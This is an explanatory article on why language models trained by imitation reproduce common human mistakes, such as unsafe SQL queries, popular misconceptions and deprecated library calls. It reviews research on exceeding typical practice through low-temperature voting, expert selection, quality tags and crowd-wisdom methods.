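# Training models to exceed the typical practice found in their data

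## Why imitation reproduces common mistakes

A large language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it by collecting an enormous body of human-written text and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit that text. Much of the text records somebody doing a task. A programmer's file shows how that programmer solved a problem, and a clinical note shows which treatment a doctor chose. Each such record is a demonstration, and the person doing the task is the demonstrator. Imitation training means training a model to predict demonstrations. It includes pretraining, the first and largest stage, which produces a base model, and supervised fine-tuning, a smaller stage that uses examples of the behaviour the developers want.

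Nearly all current language models start from imitation training, and the people they imitate make some mistakes often. Programmers leave security holes, doctors prescribe treatments with little evidence behind them, and writers use stale phrases. A model that predicts these people accurately will tend to do the same. Researchers have tried many ways of getting a model to exceed typical practice, which here means what most demonstrators do in a given situation, whether or not it is right. All of these methods have to deal with the fact that the imitation objective rewards matching bad practices as much as good ones.

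### What the loss rewards

Imitation training works by reducing a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the training text the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss there is minus the logarithm of that probability. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Now take a situation that comes up many times in the data. If a share p(y) of demonstrators did y, and the model gives y the probability q(y), the average loss is

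$$L(q) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log q(y) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term, the entropy of the data, depends only on how varied the demonstrators were, so training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the demonstrators' frequencies. It is zero only when the two are equal, so the ideal imitator matches the frequencies in the data.

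Suppose a program has to look up a customer by name in a database. Many programmers build the query by joining strings, which means pasting whatever the user typed into the text of the command. This works until a user types a quotation mark followed by a database command of their own, which the database may then run. The attack is SQL injection. The safe method uses parameters: the program sends the command and the user's text separately, so that the database treats the text purely as data. Say that 70% of programmers join strings and 30% use parameters. (The percentages are invented. The weakness is real enough that OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists security vulnerabilities in generated code among the failures its model shares with people.)

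If the model gives the safe version probability s, its average loss is −0.3 ln s − 0.7 ln(1 − s). This is lowest at s = 0.3, where it is about 0.61. A model that wrote the safe version 99% of the time would write far better code, but its loss would be about 3.23. Training would push it back towards 30%, because the loss depends on how often each version appears in the data, not on whether anyone breaks into the database.

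Because the 70% who join strings all make the same mistake, that mistake is the most likely answer from a model that imitates them. Independent errors have a different effect. Suppose 70% of people make an error when adding a long column of figures. One person forgets to carry a digit and another skips a line, so the wrong totals scatter over hundreds of values, perhaps none with more than 1% of the answers. The right total, at 30%, is still by far the most common. A model that matches these frequencies will be wrong as often as the people were, but its most likely answer is correct. Most real tasks presumably involve both kinds of error, since people copy from the same tutorials and also slip in their own ways.

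### From probabilities to one output

A model's probabilities do not fix what it writes. Something has to pick an output, and the usual control is the temperature, T. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{z} p(z)^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1 the perfect imitator writes the safe query 30% of the time. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, and the safe share becomes 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%. As T approaches zero, the sampler picks only the most likely output, so the model never writes the safe query. A low temperature is therefore wrong for the database, although it works well for the column of figures.

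Raising the temperature does not rescue the safe query either. At T = 2 its share is 39.6%, and however high T goes the share stays below one half, because the formula never changes which option ranks first. It also flattens every other choice in the program, so the code fills up with unlikely tokens. (Real samplers apply the formula token by token, so these figures are exact only if a single token decides between the two methods.)

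### Knowing and outputting

A model that reproduces common mistakes may still have the knowledge to avoid them. A base model that has just written a query vulnerable to SQL injection may also be able to complete a security manual's chapter on the subject without error. In both cases it is predicting what a person would write, and both predictions may be good. Here, a model knows something if some prompt or some measurement of its internal workings reliably reveals it, even if the model doesn't output it by default.

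There is a good argument that imitation can produce more knowledge than the demonstrators had. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night but never worked out the laws that govern it. If a model is trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal, training strengthens whatever inside the model helps it compute where Mars will be, because that lowers the loss. This is true even though Brahe could not have done the computation, since the planet's motion determines the correct answer and Brahe only recorded it. The same page acknowledges that this argument is about what is possible in principle, and notes that language models trained on orbital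 trajectories have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

The argument seems right, but it depends on the record being accurate. If the record contains errors, more knowledge helps a model copy them more faithfully. Suppose Brahe's instrument had always read slightly too high. The best predictor of his journal would then compute the true position of Mars and add the instrument's error, because the loss measures agreement with the journal. In the database query example, understanding SQL injection helps a model tell from the rest of the file whether the programmer was careful. The model then lowers its loss by following careless code with more careless code.

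Several experiments have found that models had better information than their outputs showed. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) gave three open models 128 false statements about each of several facts, then compared the probability each model gave to the true and false answers with what it wrote when asked. Meta's Llama asserted the planted falsehood in 17 answers about a city, and in ten of them it had given the true answer a higher probability. The same happened five times with Google's Gemma and once with Alibaba's Qwen, and the reverse never happened. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) presents a method for making LLaMA's answers more truthful by adjusting its internal activity while it generates them, without retraining.

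Models can also produce the same default almost every time, even when they are able to do otherwise. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding agents (models that edit software with some independence) from two providers on small programming tasks. Each task had two acceptable conventions, such as returning a result bare or inside a wrapper. With no earlier code to follow, all four agents had the same default for each pair of conventions and kept to it in 359 of 360 trials. When the existing code used the opposite convention, they followed that instead, again in 359 of 360 trials. Neither convention was a mistake, but if a default like this were unsafe, the agents would still produce it almost every time, despite being able to avoid it.

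### Repeating what people believe

The best-known test for shared errors is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Some people answer these questions wrongly because of a popular misconception. The test looks for "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that have a high likelihood in the training data. A model gives such answers because it has learned its data well, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 because it had learned its data too poorly.

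The best model was the largest GPT-3, run at temperature zero with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It gave true answers to 58% of the questions, and a person with internet access did so for 94%. Because "No comment" counted as true, the share of answers that were both true and informative may be a better comparison. That share was 21% for the model and 87% for the person. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but uninformative answer about glass, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

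The 58% is not an error rate for ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues arrived at 437 of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The remaining questions might therefore exploit some quirk of GPT-3 and have little to do with human misconceptions. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to make plain trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference to scores. In GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that they hadn't used for filtering, larger models also gave worse answers to the original questions. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some other, subtler weakness is harder to rule out, but imitation looks like the best explanation of most of the errors.

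Later models do much better. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and that the large gain came after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of outputs steer the training. It had not checked whether the feedback data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of that gain may be spurious. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, an update to the benchmark from January 2025, put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet close to the human level. It also reported that base models still scored well below chat models of equal general capability. *JT-SAFE-V2* (May 2026) lists scores of 81.9 for Qwen3-235B and 79.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2, two open Chinese models, but testers now use several formats, so these scores can't be compared directly with the original 58%.

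However, human feedback does not always make models more truthful. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that open models' accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% after general-purpose RLHF, and that the supervised fine-tuning step, which is itself imitation, caused most of the drop. Presumably, feedback has to address truthfulness to improve it.

In the 2025 update, larger base models no longer do worse, which doesn't fit the simple story well. A possible reason is that the loss rewards matching frequencies in context, and a large model may be better at recognising pages where serious questions get serious answers. Another is that the benchmark has been on the web since 2021, so newer models may have trained on it.

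The multiple-choice scores also need some discounting. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-choice version, but *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a basic classifier that gets 68.9% on it using six surface features of the answers, where guessing would get 50%. These shortcuts work partly because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial.

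### Repeating outdated code

Code allows a cleaner test, because the maintainers of a library (a package of ready-made functions) state in writing which practices are out of date. When they replace a function, they usually first mark the old one as deprecated, which means that it still works but new code should avoid it. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has replaced its function for least-squares problems twice in this way, from `torch.gels` to `torch.lstsq` in 2019 and then to `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. Years of public code using the old names is still online, and models train on it.

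Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 such replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 9,022 functions in public code that used a deprecated call and 19,103 that used its replacement. They cut each function off just before the call and had seven models write the next line, always taking the most likely token. In most cases the models used neither call. When they used one of the two, it was the deprecated one 25% to 38% of the time.

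That range is close to the 32% share of deprecated calls in the public code, which is consistent with frequency matching but is partly due to the prompts coming from the same functions in the same proportions. The breakdown by prompt is better evidence. The models chose the deprecated call in 70% to 90% of cases after code from an outdated function, and in 9% to 18% after code from an up-to-date one. So they had learned both versions and tended to continue with the one that matched the preceding code. PyTorch had one of the highest rates of deprecated calls, at roughly 50% to 70%. Many of its functions had only moved to a new module, so the surrounding code gives few clues about which version belongs there. Within the CodeGen family, the overall rate was higher in the largest model (34%) than in the smallest (25%).

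An obvious remedy is to tell the model about the change. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 models, most of them small or fairly old by 2026, using 270 library updates that came after the models were trained. Given a short description of the update, the models adopted it at least partly in about 75% of their programs, and about 43% of those programs ran. With full documentation, the share that ran rose to 66%. In some of the failures, the model went back to the old call even though the prompt included an instruction to avoid it.

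Stronger models have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, without tools or extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on functions that had stayed the same across versions and 86.1 on those that had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. Describing the wanted function without naming it improved accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but stating the library version did not help. When the models picked the wrong function, they tended to pick common ones that exist in most versions. Three models tested again with reasoning switched on scored higher overall, but the gap between stable and changing functions still widened with each release. These results are evidence that models favor common functions more than that they favor bad practice, since a common function can be valid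 and still be the wrong one for the task.

Agents can avoid some of these mistakes by looking things up. *YUL* (2026) reports that coding agents working from memory usually declare outdated versions of the libraries they depend on, especially in Maven, a build tool for Java, and in GitHub Actions, which automates tasks in code repositories. Some of those choices are deliberate, for compatibility with an old system. Outdated versions are rare with npm and PyPI, the package systems for JavaScript and Python, because agents there tend to run the package manager's own command or leave the version open. Both rely on the package manager, which has information too recent to be in the training data.

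Corrections for outdated library calls are easy to find because somebody maintains a list of replacements. Nobody keeps such a list for most of the mistakes that programmers, doctors and writers habitually make. Any method that claims to take a model beyond typical practice must therefore give the model some information about which common practices are wrong.

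## Voting out individual errors

Disagreements between demonstrators give some information about which practices are wrong. When their mistakes are independent, as with the column of figures, sampling at a low temperature can pick out the right answer. This method needs no new data or further training.

### Beating the best demonstrator

Beating the average demonstrator is a low bar, since many of the demonstrators do it themselves. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, set a higher one. Suppose that k demonstrators supplied the data, and that demonstrator i responds to situation x with y with probability f_i(y|x). Let R(f) be the average score that responses drawn from f earn on a set of test situations. Transcendence is the case in which the trained model scores higher than the best of the demonstrators:

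$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Sampling at temperature 1 cannot achieve this if every demonstrator contributes equally to every kind of situation. The ideal imitator then gives each response the average of the demonstrators' probabilities. Expected scores are linear in those probabilities, so the model's score is the average of the demonstrators' scores, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it:

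$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

It is as if the model picked a demonstrator at random for each question and copied that person's answer. With three demonstrators who score 50, 60 and 70, it scores 60. More data or a larger model would not help, because the proof already assumes a perfect fit. (The result can fail if people contribute more on the subjects they know best.)

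At a temperature near zero, the model gives only the response with the highest average probability. In effect each demonstrator has one vote, divided among the possible responses according to how often that person would choose each, and the response with the largest total wins. The model's score is then no longer an average of the demonstrators' scores, so the proof above doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues show that sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence if, and only if, the winner of this vote outscores the best demonstrator. (Their temperature formula differs slightly from the one given earlier, but near zero both pick only the most likely response.)

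*Transcendence*, a blog post by Zhang and Malach (2024) on the same work, illustrates this with two poor demonstrators. To use invented numbers, suppose each chooses the right action 40% of the time and one particular wrong action the other 60%, but their wrong actions differ. Averaging them gives 40% for the right action and 30% for each mistake. A model that always picks the likeliest action is therefore always right, even though both demonstrators are usually wrong.

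The gain can be much larger than that. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a case where each demonstrator is perfect in one area and chooses at random everywhere else. With ten demonstrators, ten areas of equal size and 20 possible responses, each demonstrator is right only 14.5% of the time. But the random choices spread out evenly, so the right response gets 14.5% of the probability, each wrong one gets 4.5%, and the vote is right every time. This result depends entirely on demonstrators guessing at random outside their area, which people seldom do.

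### How many have to be right

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the arithmetic for two options in 1785, and it is now known as the jury theorem. Suppose that 11 people vote, that each is right with probability p, and that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

$$P = \sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{11-j}$$

If 11 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 voters, this rises to about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% with 101. Adding voters therefore makes the more likely outcome even more likely, whether that outcome is right or wrong.

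In the database example, 30% of programmers write the safe query, so a majority vote among eleven programmers drawn at random would choose it about 8% of the time. Near temperature zero, a model trained on the work of many thousands of programmers behaves like a majority vote among a very large group, so it does worse than the average programmer.

With more than two options, as in the column of figures, the right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority.

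The theorem's assumption that voters err independently matters as much as how accurate they are. Suppose people are right 60% of the time on average. If 60% of them are right on any given question, a large vote is right on nearly every question. If instead everyone is right on the same 60% of questions and shares the same misconception about the rest, the vote is right 60% of the time, no better than a single person. The demonstrators' average accuracy is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether voting will help. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence premise as "notoriously violated", and prove a more modest theorem in which large crowds can still be wrong but do better than small groups.

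### The chess experiment

Chess is convenient for testing this because ratings measure players' skill fairly well. Zhang and colleagues drew on about a billion games from 2023 on the website Lichess. They trained models to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. Each model had 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. None was given a board, the rules or anyone's rating.

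Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three difficulty levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, although another passage in the paper gives a rating nearer 1450 for the 1000 model. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts. The 1500 model did not outperform the players in its data at any temperature.

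A gain of 500 points means the stronger player should score about 95% against the weaker one. The ratings are rough because they rest on a few hundred games against one program, but measurement error seems unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Maia 1, a different kind of network, showed an earlier sign of the effect. Zhang and Malach report that it learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500.

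To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish estimate the 1000 model's chance of winning after each move in 100 games, and compared this with the estimate for the moves it would have made at temperature 1. The low temperature raised the average estimate from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most positions gained little and a few gained more than five percentage points, as one would expect if voting mainly removes occasional blunders. The model was still not a strong player. It chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%, so the most popular move among weak players was usually not the best one.

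The vote here is partly hypothetical. There are so many possible games that a position after about the fifteenth move has usually never occurred before, so no two demonstrators can have voted on it. The model must be generalising from similar positions to what its players would do in this one. This makes the result more interesting than a tally of recorded moves, but it also means the theory doesn't apply directly to the experiment, because it assumes that every demonstrator covers every situation.

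Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 model to a lack of diversity. Their suggestion is that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, whereas a 1500 player is not just a 2000 player who slips. Averaging removes the slips but can't add ideas that the players lack. To check, they sampled a million games from each dataset, took the positions in which they had more than 100 recorded moves, and calculated the entropy of the players' choices:

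$$\frac{-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)}{\log_2 n}$$

Here p(y) is the share of players who chose move y and n is the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally popular. The average was highest in the data with the 1000 cap, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. The measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. Variety is also a poor measure of independent error, since strong players may choose different good moves and weak players may all make the same mistake. All three models finished near 1500, so that may be about as well as a model of this size can play without a board. Training the same model on much stronger players' games would help distinguish these explanations.

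### Voting in language

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same idea with written facts. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, which a pretrained model could not already know. They then simulated demonstrators who each believed some of the facts and were wrong about the rest. Each demonstrator's errors were random, and each error replaced an item with another of the same type, such as one country with another. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on ten million paragraphs of simple sentences that the demonstrators wrote about their beliefs.

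With 100 demonstrators who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the demonstrators' 20%. On a typical fact, about 20 demonstrators agree on the correct answer and the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones, so the correct answer is by far the most common. The number of demonstrators matters because a small group may not contain the correct answer. With five demonstrators, there is a 33% chance that none of them has a given fact right.

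Abreu and colleagues made the errors in this experiment independent, but they acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) directly varied whether errors were shared. The training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. In one version the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in the other they all followed the same false rule for that type of problem. An 86-million-parameter model that always chose the most likely token solved 52.8% of new problems after training on the random errors and 35.5% after training on the consistent ones. Smaller models showed the same pattern. Half the training solutions were correct, so 52.8% is only slightly better than the data, but the gap between the two versions is good evidence that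 shared errors do more damage than random ones.

Another of Krestnikov's experiments isolates the effect of dividing wrong solutions between false rules. When all the wrong solutions followed one false rule, a very small model assigned a higher probability to the correct solution than to the wrong one in 47% of comparisons. When they were divided between two false rules, this rose to 79%, although the share of probability on correct solutions stayed at 48%. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov took the increase as evidence that training favours truth because true rules are simpler, but has since withdrawn that claim.

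The models showed a small preference for the truth beyond what vote splitting explains. At 86 million parameters, correct solutions received 59% of the probability against all the possible random errors, where exact frequency matching would give 50%. But in nearly every version of the experiment, the models showed no such preference over a consistent false rule. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The share of programmers who join strings, 70%, falls between the 60% and 80% tested. Krestnikov's models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to commercial models.

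Evidence from ordinary text is more limited. Zhang and colleagues ran several existing language models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, and found that lower temperatures improved their scores. This shows that a low temperature helps with language, but it does not show that it produces transcendence, because the researchers did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

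Having many ways to express the same answer also complicates the vote. Suppose 60% of programmers write a safe query, split equally among three versions, while the other 40% all write the same unsafe one by joining strings. The most likely version is unsafe, even though most programmers avoid it. One remedy is to sample many complete answers and count equivalent ones together. Abreu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of voting improved a model's performance. It works for a sum or a multiple-choice question, where matching answers are easy to identify, but is much less useful for prose. Nobody can tally essays this way, and always picking the most likely next phrase tends to produce clichés.

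### Models of judges

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found something similar in the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 11 personality-test scores per patient to rate how likely 861 patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted their ratings from the same scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, 86% of the equations predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated.

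The gain was small. The average correlation with the true diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their models. Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. Tiredness, boredom and distraction lead them to rate the same profile differently on different days, and an equation applies the same weights every time. The difference in correlation between model and judge is

$$\Delta = G R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

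R_s measures how well a linear equation predicts the judge's judgements, and R_e measures how well another predicts the diagnosis. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, and C is the correlation between their prediction errors. The first term is what the model gains by being consistent, and the second is what it loses by leaving out any valid judgement that a weighted sum can't express. Using Goldberg's average figures, the gain is about 0.07 and the loss is about 0.05.

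Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings. The average had a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical individual or the typical model. A model fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A similar limit may apply to the chess model with the 1500 cap.

Later studies mostly support Goldberg's finding. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 of them and found that models of judges were more accurate overall than the judges themselves. The results varied widely and did not clearly depend on whether the judges were experts. The exceptions include a study of 40 general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant, in which the models did slightly worse than the doctors.

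It is less clear that these equations capture what the judge knows. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared them with equations whose weights were random except for their sign, which was set so that each score counted in the right direction. On Goldberg's patients, the random equations averaged 0.30, almost the same as the models of the psychologists, and equations that weighted every score equally reached 0.34. Equal weights also beat the models of the judges in four other comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from applying any sensible rule consistently, rather than from the particular weights that experts use.

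The limits of the approach were already known. Goldberg quotes a 1965 book by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who pointed out that if judges "have common misconceptions" about the evidence, a model of those judges will also weight it wrongly.

The improvement that Zhang and colleagues call "transcendence" seems to come from an ensemble effect, the familiar finding that combining many noisy predictors beats most of them individually, and they make this connection themselves. They add that ordinary imitation training builds the ensemble unintentionally, inside a single model that can apply it to positions nobody has played. They also say that their results show only the removal of errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Chess programs such as AlphaZero did go far beyond human players, but they learned from the results of games against themselves,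 and a vote over human moves can't supply that information.

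## Drawing on the minority who know better

In the database example, 30% of programmers write the safe query, and a majority vote discards their answer. The data already contains the right practice, but the model needs a way to distinguish the programmers who follow it from the rest.

### People write about what they know

Sometimes a question's subject is enough to make a model answer like an expert. Lawyers write most of the text about contract law, and pharmacists write most of the text about drug interactions, so a model that only matches the frequencies in its data will mostly answer contract questions like a lawyer and drug questions like a pharmacist. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. Unlike voting, it can help even when everyone outside a field shares the same misconception, and it doesn't need a low temperature.

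They derive a condition for two experts, a and b. Let g(a|x) be the share of the text about topic x that comes from a, so that g(b|x) = 1 − g(a|x), and let r_a(x) and r_b(x) be the average scores of their answers. At temperature 1, the ideal imitator's score on that topic is

$$g(a|x)\,r_a(x) + g(b|x)\,r_b(x)$$

Subtracting r_a(x) leaves g(b|x)[r_b(x) − r_a(x)], and the model beats a only if this is positive on average over the test topics. By the same reasoning, it beats b only if the average of g(a|x)[r_a(x) − r_b(x)] is positive. Adding the two requirements gives

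$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

In words, each expert must tend to write more on the topics where they are the better of the two. (If both write the same amount in total and the test covers topics in the same proportions as the training text, this is exactly a positive covariance between skill and output.)

Suppose a lawyer and a pharmacist each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 40% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 65%. If they write equal amounts and each devotes 80% of their writing to their own field, a model that imitates them is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of the time. If each devotes 80% to the other's field, the model is right only 50% of the time, which is worse than either of them.

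A low temperature exaggerates both outcomes. If each person always gives the same answer to the same question, a model near temperature zero gives the answer of whoever wrote more on the subject, so it scores 90% in the good case and 40% in the bad one.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee transcendence, because the sum can be positive even when one of the two requirements fails. Suppose the lawyer is right about drug interactions 80% of the time and the pharmacist 85%. With the same 80% shares, the imitator scores 82%, which is above the pharmacist's average of 62.5% but below the lawyer's 85%.

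To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided their network of about 54,500 fictional facts into 5,000 areas. Each simulated expert knew 1% of the facts in one set of runs and 10% in another, with more knowledge of some areas than others. An expert who was right about a share s of an area wrote down each fact from it with probability

$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

At α = 1, experts wrote nothing about areas they knew nothing about. At α = 0.8, the lowest value tested, they wrote down a fifth of what they believed about such areas, all of it wrong. With enough experts, GPT-2's accuracy came close to 100% at both levels of knowledge, and it rose consistently as α increased.

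This supports the theory, but the test was fairly easy. The false beliefs were again random, so voting could remove many of them. Even at α = 0.8, experts were five times as likely to write down a fact from an area they had mastered as one from an area they knew nothing about, which is presumably a stronger preference than real people have.

Selection by subject also fails when experts and non-experts write about the same thing. Security specialists write much of the text explaining SQL injection, which helps a base model complete a manual on it. But ordinary programmers write most everyday database code, and a request for a query usually comes in the middle of such code.

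### Combining what different experts know

Sometimes no single demonstrator knows the answer, but two each know half of it. Abreu and colleagues call it skill generalisation when a model succeeds in such cases. They tested for it with questions that join two facts, such as who heads the government of the place where a certain person died. One expert knew the place and another knew the head of government. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts, this time without errors. To teach the format, they also included 80,000 joined facts for which one expert knew both halves.

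The model learned the single facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34% of the questions that required combining facts from two experts. Always guessing the most common answer to the second half of the question would have scored 20%. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. Letting it write down the intermediate answer first raised it above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this extra step turns the problem back into skill selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

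They attribute the model's success to a bias in training towards simple solutions. A model can memorise every joined fact separately, or it can store the single facts and a rule for joining them. Once the joined examples outnumber the single facts by enough, the second option takes less storage. But the 80,000 joined examples already outnumbered the 54,500 single facts, and the model still failed on two-thirds of the questions. Either the rule takes a lot of storage or the bias towards simplicity is weak.

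### Asking for better work

A prompt also contains clues about how competent its author is, and an accurate predictor will use them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes an early demonstration with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. Codex wrote 158 short functions. Before each one, the prompt showed three other functions, which were either all correct or all contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider in larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

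The buggy prompts are unlikely to have just confused the model, according to the paper, because GitHub contains plenty of bugs of this kind. The trend with model size also seems to count against confusion, since a larger model should be harder to confuse but better at judging how careful the code's author is.

Later studies found related weaknesses in other models. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave models half-written functions in which they had changed an operator. A single potential bug cut the pass rate of CodeGen, an open model with two billion parameters, by more than half. This differs somewhat from the Codex result because the flaw was part of the program under test, so a careful programmer would also have had to notice it and work around it. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*,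 tested seven models on bug-prone code from real projects. The models were about as likely to write a buggy version as a correct one, and they did much better on normal code. Some of that difference may arise simply because people make mistakes in code that is hard to write.

There is less evidence on current models. The coding agents in *Precedent or Intent?* nearly always followed the existing convention, so surrounding code still strongly influences agents in 2026. Those conventions were harmless, though, and an agent with further training in writing good code may well avoid a bug that a base model would repeat.

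Whether it helps to ask for expert work depends on what such requests accompanied in the training data. If c is a comment or label that appears with some of the demonstrations, then the share of those demonstrations that follow practice y is, by Bayes' rule,

$$p(y|c) = \frac{p(y)\,p(c|y)}{\sum_z p(z)\,p(c|z)}$$

Suppose the comment "secure code" appears above 20% of the safe queries and 15% of the unsafe ones. An imitator given this comment writes the safe query 36% of the time, up from 30%. If it is instead given a note that a security team has reviewed the file, and that note appears above 50% of the safe queries and 5% of the unsafe ones, the safe share would rise to 81%. (These figures are invented too.) A low temperature would then raise the share further, because the safe query is now the most likely output.

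People seldom label their own work so informatively, but developers can add the labels. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) suggests tagging training code by quality, then using the high-quality tag to prompt the model. The Decision Transformer (2021) applied a similar idea to games and simulated robots. Its training data recorded the total reward still to come at each step, and the user then asked for a high total. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues used automatic scores to mark passages of text as good or bad, and generating from the "good" marker greatly reduced toxic output. Tagging keeps the poor examples in the training data, so the model can still learn whatever is useful in them.

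Much of the recent work tags texts by source rather than quality. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each document's web address before its text, then dropped the addresses towards the end of training so that the model would also work without them. This sped up pretraining by up to 33%, and prompting with a suitable tag further improved results and reduced harmful output. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose developers tagged its training text with content type, language, domain and source.

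Tagging documents by source avoids the need to judge each one, but someone still has to know which source to ask for. A medical journal's web address is a useful tag only if the journal is better than the average web page, and the tag won't remove errors that the journal's authors share.

Tags can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that training with tags made models worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt. Presumably the models had come to depend on the tags for that information, which is a problem when a user doesn't supply one.

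Requesting a higher score than any in the data may not improve a model's output. For example, a user might request play at 2000 from a chess model trained on games tagged with the players' ratings, none above 1500. Training included no games with the 2000 tag, so it did not determine how the model should respond to it. The model might play like a 1500, extend the trend from the lower tags and make fewer blunders, or play worse because the tag is unfamiliar. But the higher number can't supply the ideas that, according to Zhang and colleagues, a 1500 player lacks.

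The best tag that occurs in the data can also mislead if it records a result, because results depend on luck as well as skill. For example, a doctor whose patient would have recovered anyway gets the same tag as one who chose the right drug.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Asking for a tag requires somebody to know which tag marks better work. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found a way to identify a knowledgeable minority without anyone having to know this. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

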